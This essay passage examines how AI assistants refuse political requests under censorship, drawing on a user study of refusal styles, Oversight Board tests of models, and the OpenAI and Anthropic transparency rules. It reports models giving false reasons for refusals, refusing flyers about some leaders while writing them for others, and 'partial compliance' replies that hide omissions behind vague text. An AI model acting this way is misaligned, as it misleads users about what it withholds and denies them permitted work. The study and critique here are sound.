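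An assistant's vague answer may please users more than an honest refusal does, but then destroy the company's legitimacy when they learn what the answer left out. The best experiment on ways of refusing took place in the United States and measured people's reactions before they could learn what was left out.

### An American experiment with five kinds of reply

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to put eight questions each to mock chatbots and rate the replies, 3,840 in all. The questions sounded innocent, such as how to make fire without matches. Participants also read a motive, harmless or harmful, to imagine as their own. For the fire question, the motive was either learning survival skills for a camping trip or preparing to destroy evidence of a crime.

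GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question in advance. The first was a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that." The second refused and gave a reason. The third, a redirection, declined but suggested resources on a safer, related subject. The fourth, "partial compliance," discussed the subject in general terms without useful specifics. The fifth answered in full. Each participant saw every kind of refusal once and full answers to the other four questions. The table shows how many points lower each kind of refusal scored than a full answer on seven-point scales.

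| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 3.45 | 2.98 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.68 | 2.19 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Redirection | 2.74 | 2.25 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Partial compliance | 1.41 | 1.21 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Partial compliance did less than half the damage of a flat refusal on every measure. The motive that participants imagined made almost no difference.

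Giving a reason improved legitimacy more than satisfaction, if the last two columns, transparency and ethical appropriateness, are a fair guide to legitimacy. It recovered 58 percent of the perceived transparency that a flat refusal lost and 39 percent of the perceived ethical appropriateness, but only 22 percent of the satisfaction. Earlier user studies also generally favoured refusals with explanations and alternatives, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025).

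The success of partial compliance is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without stating any refusal. Their sample reply about chemistry mentions "several chemical reactions" without naming one. Participants rated these replies 1.34 points less compliant, so they could tell that the answers were incomplete. Yet they rated them slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason.

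In a censored environment, such a reply leaves out information without users noticing, much like the empty answers that made the Shanghai lawyer distrust Chinese assistants. The refusal style that Americans liked best may therefore be close to one that some Chinese users already resent.

Nobody has shown that the American result holds in censored countries. None of the 20 questions concerned banned history or protest, and participants were acting out a motive and had nothing at stake. They also rated each reply immediately, before they could discover what it had left out. Zheng and colleagues warn that people in other cultures may react differently.

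The experiment also didn't test a partial answer that admits what it leaves out. The closest response it tested was redirection, which participants liked about as little as an explained refusal. Unlike redirection, which changes the subject, an honest partial answer would say something useful about the original one. It might lower satisfaction by more than partial compliance did (1.41 points) but less than redirection did (2.74 points), though this is only a guess.

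An experiment in China could test whether admitting that an answer is incomplete helps keep users' trust. Half the participants would read a partial answer that includes this admission, and half would read the same answer without it. The researchers would then tell some people in each group what was missing. If the admission helps, the people who had read it should lose less trust at that point, even if they had liked the answer less at first.

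Participants' ratings depended most on whether a reply matched their view of how much information the chatbot should share. This is another reason not to assume that people see refusals as legitimate just because they are used to them. Someone in China may expect an assistant to refuse a question about Tiananmen and still believe it should answer.

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they seldom used partial compliance. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last. The researchers see this as a gap between what training encourages and what users want. But if a company closed the gap by rewarding vagueness, users in censored countries would get more omissions they could not see.

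### Explaining removals on social media

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell users the specific reason it removed their posts, including whether a government had requested the removal. Meta adopted the recommendation in 2024 and published evidence that users were receiving the notices. This shows that a large company can explain removals routinely, but not that users found the removals fairer or changed what they posted.

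The Chinese evidence on those two points comes from two studies of censorship, neither of which isolated the effect of giving a reason. Wenqing Cheng's survey linked notices with more trust in Weibo's algorithms, while Roberts found that removals tended to keep people writing about a subject. Notices might therefore make a platform seem more trustworthy without persuading anyone to drop the subject.

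An assistant that refuses a question also has more to explain than a social network that deletes a post. Someone whose post is deleted knows what it said, so the notice only has to give the reason for removing it, but someone who asks an assistant a question doesn't know what the full answer would have been. A useful explanation would have to describe what is missing and why.

### False reasons

A false reason for refusing can do more harm than no reason, and assistants often give false ones. When the Oversight Board asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flyers criticising President Erdoğan of Turkey, one refusal read, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But the model wrote all five flyers that the Board requested about King Charles and four of the five about Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile. Gemini 3 Pro once refused a flyer about Xi Jinping on the grounds that it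 did not write protest flyers, but it wrote every flyer requested about the leaders of Turkey, Taiwan, Japan, Chile, Britain and the United States.

Eight of the ten models sometimes claimed that they could not create material targeting particular political leaders, but created it at other times. They were more likely to create it when the leader came from a permissive place.

Other replies cited a real law that did not apply. The Oversight Board sent Gemini 3 Pro a request from Australia for a flyer about the King of Thailand. Gemini refused on the grounds that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to the monarchy. Those laws do restrict such a flyer in Thailand, but they do not explain why a company should refuse to write one for somebody in Australia.

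A flat refusal gives the user no claim to disprove, but if the assistant claims to be following a universal rule, one more question can show that to be false. If the student in Guangzhou asked the question about Paris and got an answer, they would have more reason to suspect political limits. They would also know that the assistant had told them something false, and might doubt its other answers.

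The company may not have intended to deceive anyone. A model generates its reason for refusing the same way it generates the rest of its reply, as plausible text, which may have little to do with what caused the refusal. The Oversight Board warns that models still present these reasons confidently, as if they were factual. In the essay *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor calls the variety of these explanations potentially "highly misleading".

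A reliable reason for a refusal therefore has to come from what the company knows about its system. If a filter blocks a question, the service can display the rule that the filter enforces. If the limit is in the model's weights, the company may not know why the model refuses. The assistant might then have to admit that it won't help and that the cause is unclear. That answer would be unsatisfying, but users could not show it to be false by asking a follow-up question about Paris.

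Even an accurate explanation of what a model refuses can go out of date within months. Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues in the summer of 2025. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2 and 3.9 percent, but they changed without announcement. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more material about Israel in August, and GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion in early September. Texas legislators passed a bill on mailed abortion pills at around the same time, though the timing does not prove a connection.

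### Notices that name the restriction

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice would name the restriction and the jurisdiction it comes from. Someone in Brisbane who asked for a flyer about the Thai king might learn that the assistant was applying Thailand's lèse-majesté law. They would then know whom to challenge, and could ask the company why it applied Thai law to a request from Australia.

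The proposal covers altered answers as well as refusals, so it could turn some unseen omissions into partial answers that tell users something is missing. This would be its greatest benefit in a censored environment, but also the hardest to deliver. A company can attach a notice to a limit it imposed deliberately. But if state-controlled media in the training data have slanted an answer, the company may have no rule to name and may not know about the slant. The Oversight Board asks companies to look for such unintended restrictions at every stage, from choosing data to releasing the product, and to correct them.

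Users also need a way to check that a notice is true. The Oversight Board proposes that companies publish how they respond to government requests affecting a model's training, pre-release review and later operation. It also proposes that they publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law. Google, Meta and X already disclose some information about government requests to remove content. If an AI company did the same, a journalist could, for example, compare its notices in Turkey with the requests it reported from the Turkish government.

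Informal pressure would be easier to hide, because an official might warn a company's local manager over lunch and leave no written request to disclose. The Oversight Board includes informal pressure in its proposal, but outsiders would largely have to trust the company to report it. Domestic companies would have the least freedom to report it, because the government pressuring them also decides whether they may operate.

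Some social networks limit the reach of restrictive laws by blocking content only in the country that prohibits it. An AI company could refuse to write the flyer about the Thai king for people in Thailand but write it for everyone else. The user in Brisbane would then get the flyer. An activist in Bangkok would still get a refusal, and a clear notice would not make the activist accept the law. But the activist might blame the Thai government for the restriction and give the company some credit for admitting it.

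The Oversight Board also wants developers to pass this information on to business customers. A school or charity that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can unknowingly inherit political limits, and would then be unable to tell users the real reason for a refusal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). This value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

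An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains commitments that matter to people under censorship. Under it, users should be able to learn the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour and the reasons for them. OpenAI also promised further transparency when it changed that behaviour significantly because of local laws, especially where human rights were at stake. If the assistant cannot carry out an instruction, it should say so explicitly and then do the rest of what the user asked, where possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, so these commitments probably survive in some form.

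The 2025 text also has two gaps. It allows local versions to depart from its principles when the law requires it, and it only encourages outside developers to follow the principles on transparency. Someone in Iran using an OpenAI model through another company's app might therefore get a limited answer with no explanation.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. A passage quoted in the commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to decline all or part of a task and, if prudent, to keep its reasons private. But Claude should be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector", and should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying it is the best it can do.

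That last rule forbids partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues defined it. OpenAI allows "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as the safety rules permit. Such an answer could be candid or evasive, depending on whether the assistant admits that something is missing.

Anthropic's rule more clearly protects a user in Guangzhou from hidden gaps in an assistant's answers, while OpenAI's promise about local laws is more likely to reveal whether a government is responsible for a gap. An assistant that followed both would admit every gap and name any law behind it.

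Both companies' documents are also relevant to political requests. The 2025 Model Spec commits OpenAI to preventing the use of its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". According to a University of Oxford commentary, the standards in Claude's constitution overlap with the rights to information and political freedom. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude models often declined to give a yes-or-no opinion about a government and instead supplied facts or several points of view.

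An even-handed assistant should treat a flyer about Xi Jinping the same way as one about Donald Trump, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Anthropic released that model before publishing its January 2026 constitution, so the result does not show whether newer models follow the constitution. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

### A question about a banned massacre

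Suppose a student in Chengdu asks a foreign AI assistant what happened in Beijing in June 1989 and how to contact the families of people who died. A flat refusal would be "I can't help with that." A vague answer might read: "June 1989 was a significant time in Beijing. Students had gathered to call for reform, and the authorities took steps to restore order. Many families have their own memories of the period."

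A candid partial answer could be almost as short:

> On 4 June 1989, Chinese troops crushed student-led protests in Beijing, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. I'm leaving out how to contact the victims' families because the authorities may be watching them, and a message from a stranger could cause trouble for them and you. I would do the same in any country where a victim's family might be at similar risk. China censors this subject, and Chinese online services may suspend your account if you keep raising it.

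The judgements in the table are inferences from the American experiment, the Shanghai interviews and tests of models. Nobody has tried these replies on users in a censored country.

| Reply | Honesty | Usefulness | User safety | Consistency across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Admits that it withholds something but not why | None | No warning, and the student may take the question to a riskier service | Poor if the assistant describes massacres elsewhere |
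| Vague answer | Misleading, because it looks complete | Very low | No hint that the subject is dangerous to discuss | Poor, and hard for the student to detect |
| Candid partial answer | High if the stated reason is the real one | High | Best of the three, if the warning is accurate | Good if the assistant protects families elsewhere too |

A student who knew nothing about the killings might still give the vague answer the highest rating, but one who knew about them might conclude that the foreign assistant was no better than a Chinese one.

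In the candid answer, the assistant withholds very little, because a foreign company has no safety reason to stay silent about the massacre itself. The assistant can warn users about surveillance without hiding the history.

A Chinese company could hardly give that answer under Article 4. Its most honest option might be to write, "Regulations do not allow this service to discuss the events of June 1989." The student would learn nothing about the killings but would know that the service was withholding information because of government rules. The government would have reason to dislike even this sentence, since the block page in Roberts's experiment made people more likely to keep reading about the subject.

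### A request to organise a protest

Suppose a factory in Guangdong owes its workers two months' wages. One of them asks an AI assistant for a flyer inviting colleagues to a peaceful march, and for advice on how to stop the police from tracking their phones. A flat refusal would be "I can't help with that." A vague answer might be: "Workers can raise concerns in many ways. Clear communication and respect for local procedures often lead to good results, and it is wise to think about privacy."

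A candid reply might be:

> Here is a draft: "We have worked for two months without pay. Join us on Friday to ask for the wages we are owed." Sharing it is risky, because organising outside the official union is illegal in China and the police have arrested workers for trying to form a union. Collecting payslips and attendance records for an arbitration claim would be safer. I won't advise you on how to stop the police from tracking phones, because the company that runs this service does not allow advice on evading the police in any country.

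These judgements are also inferences. The flat refusal is honest as far as it goes, but it gives the worker neither a flyer nor a warning. If the assistant would write the same flyer for workers in Lyon, its refusal is also inconsistent, as the Chinese models' responses were when Liu and colleagues changed only the country. The vague answer has the same faults, but its friendly advice makes them harder to notice. A worker in a hurry might ask several more questions before realising that the assistant will not help.

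The candid reply is the most useful of the three, and the worker can check its reason by asking about Paris, since the reason is true only if the company enforces the rule there. The reply is open to criticism on safety from both sides. Someone might share the flyer despite the warning and be detained, while people who march anyway may be easier to trace because the assistant wouldn't discuss their phones.

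A company that put safety first might make the opposite choice and explain how to protect a phone but decline to write the flyer. It would be treating Guangdong differently from Lyon because the police in Guangdong are more dangerous. That could be fair if the company applied the same test of danger everywhere, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and the assistant told the worker about it. The worker might still object that the result was exactly what the Chinese government wanted. But knowing the true reason, they could at least dispute the company's judgement of the danger or write the flyer themselves.
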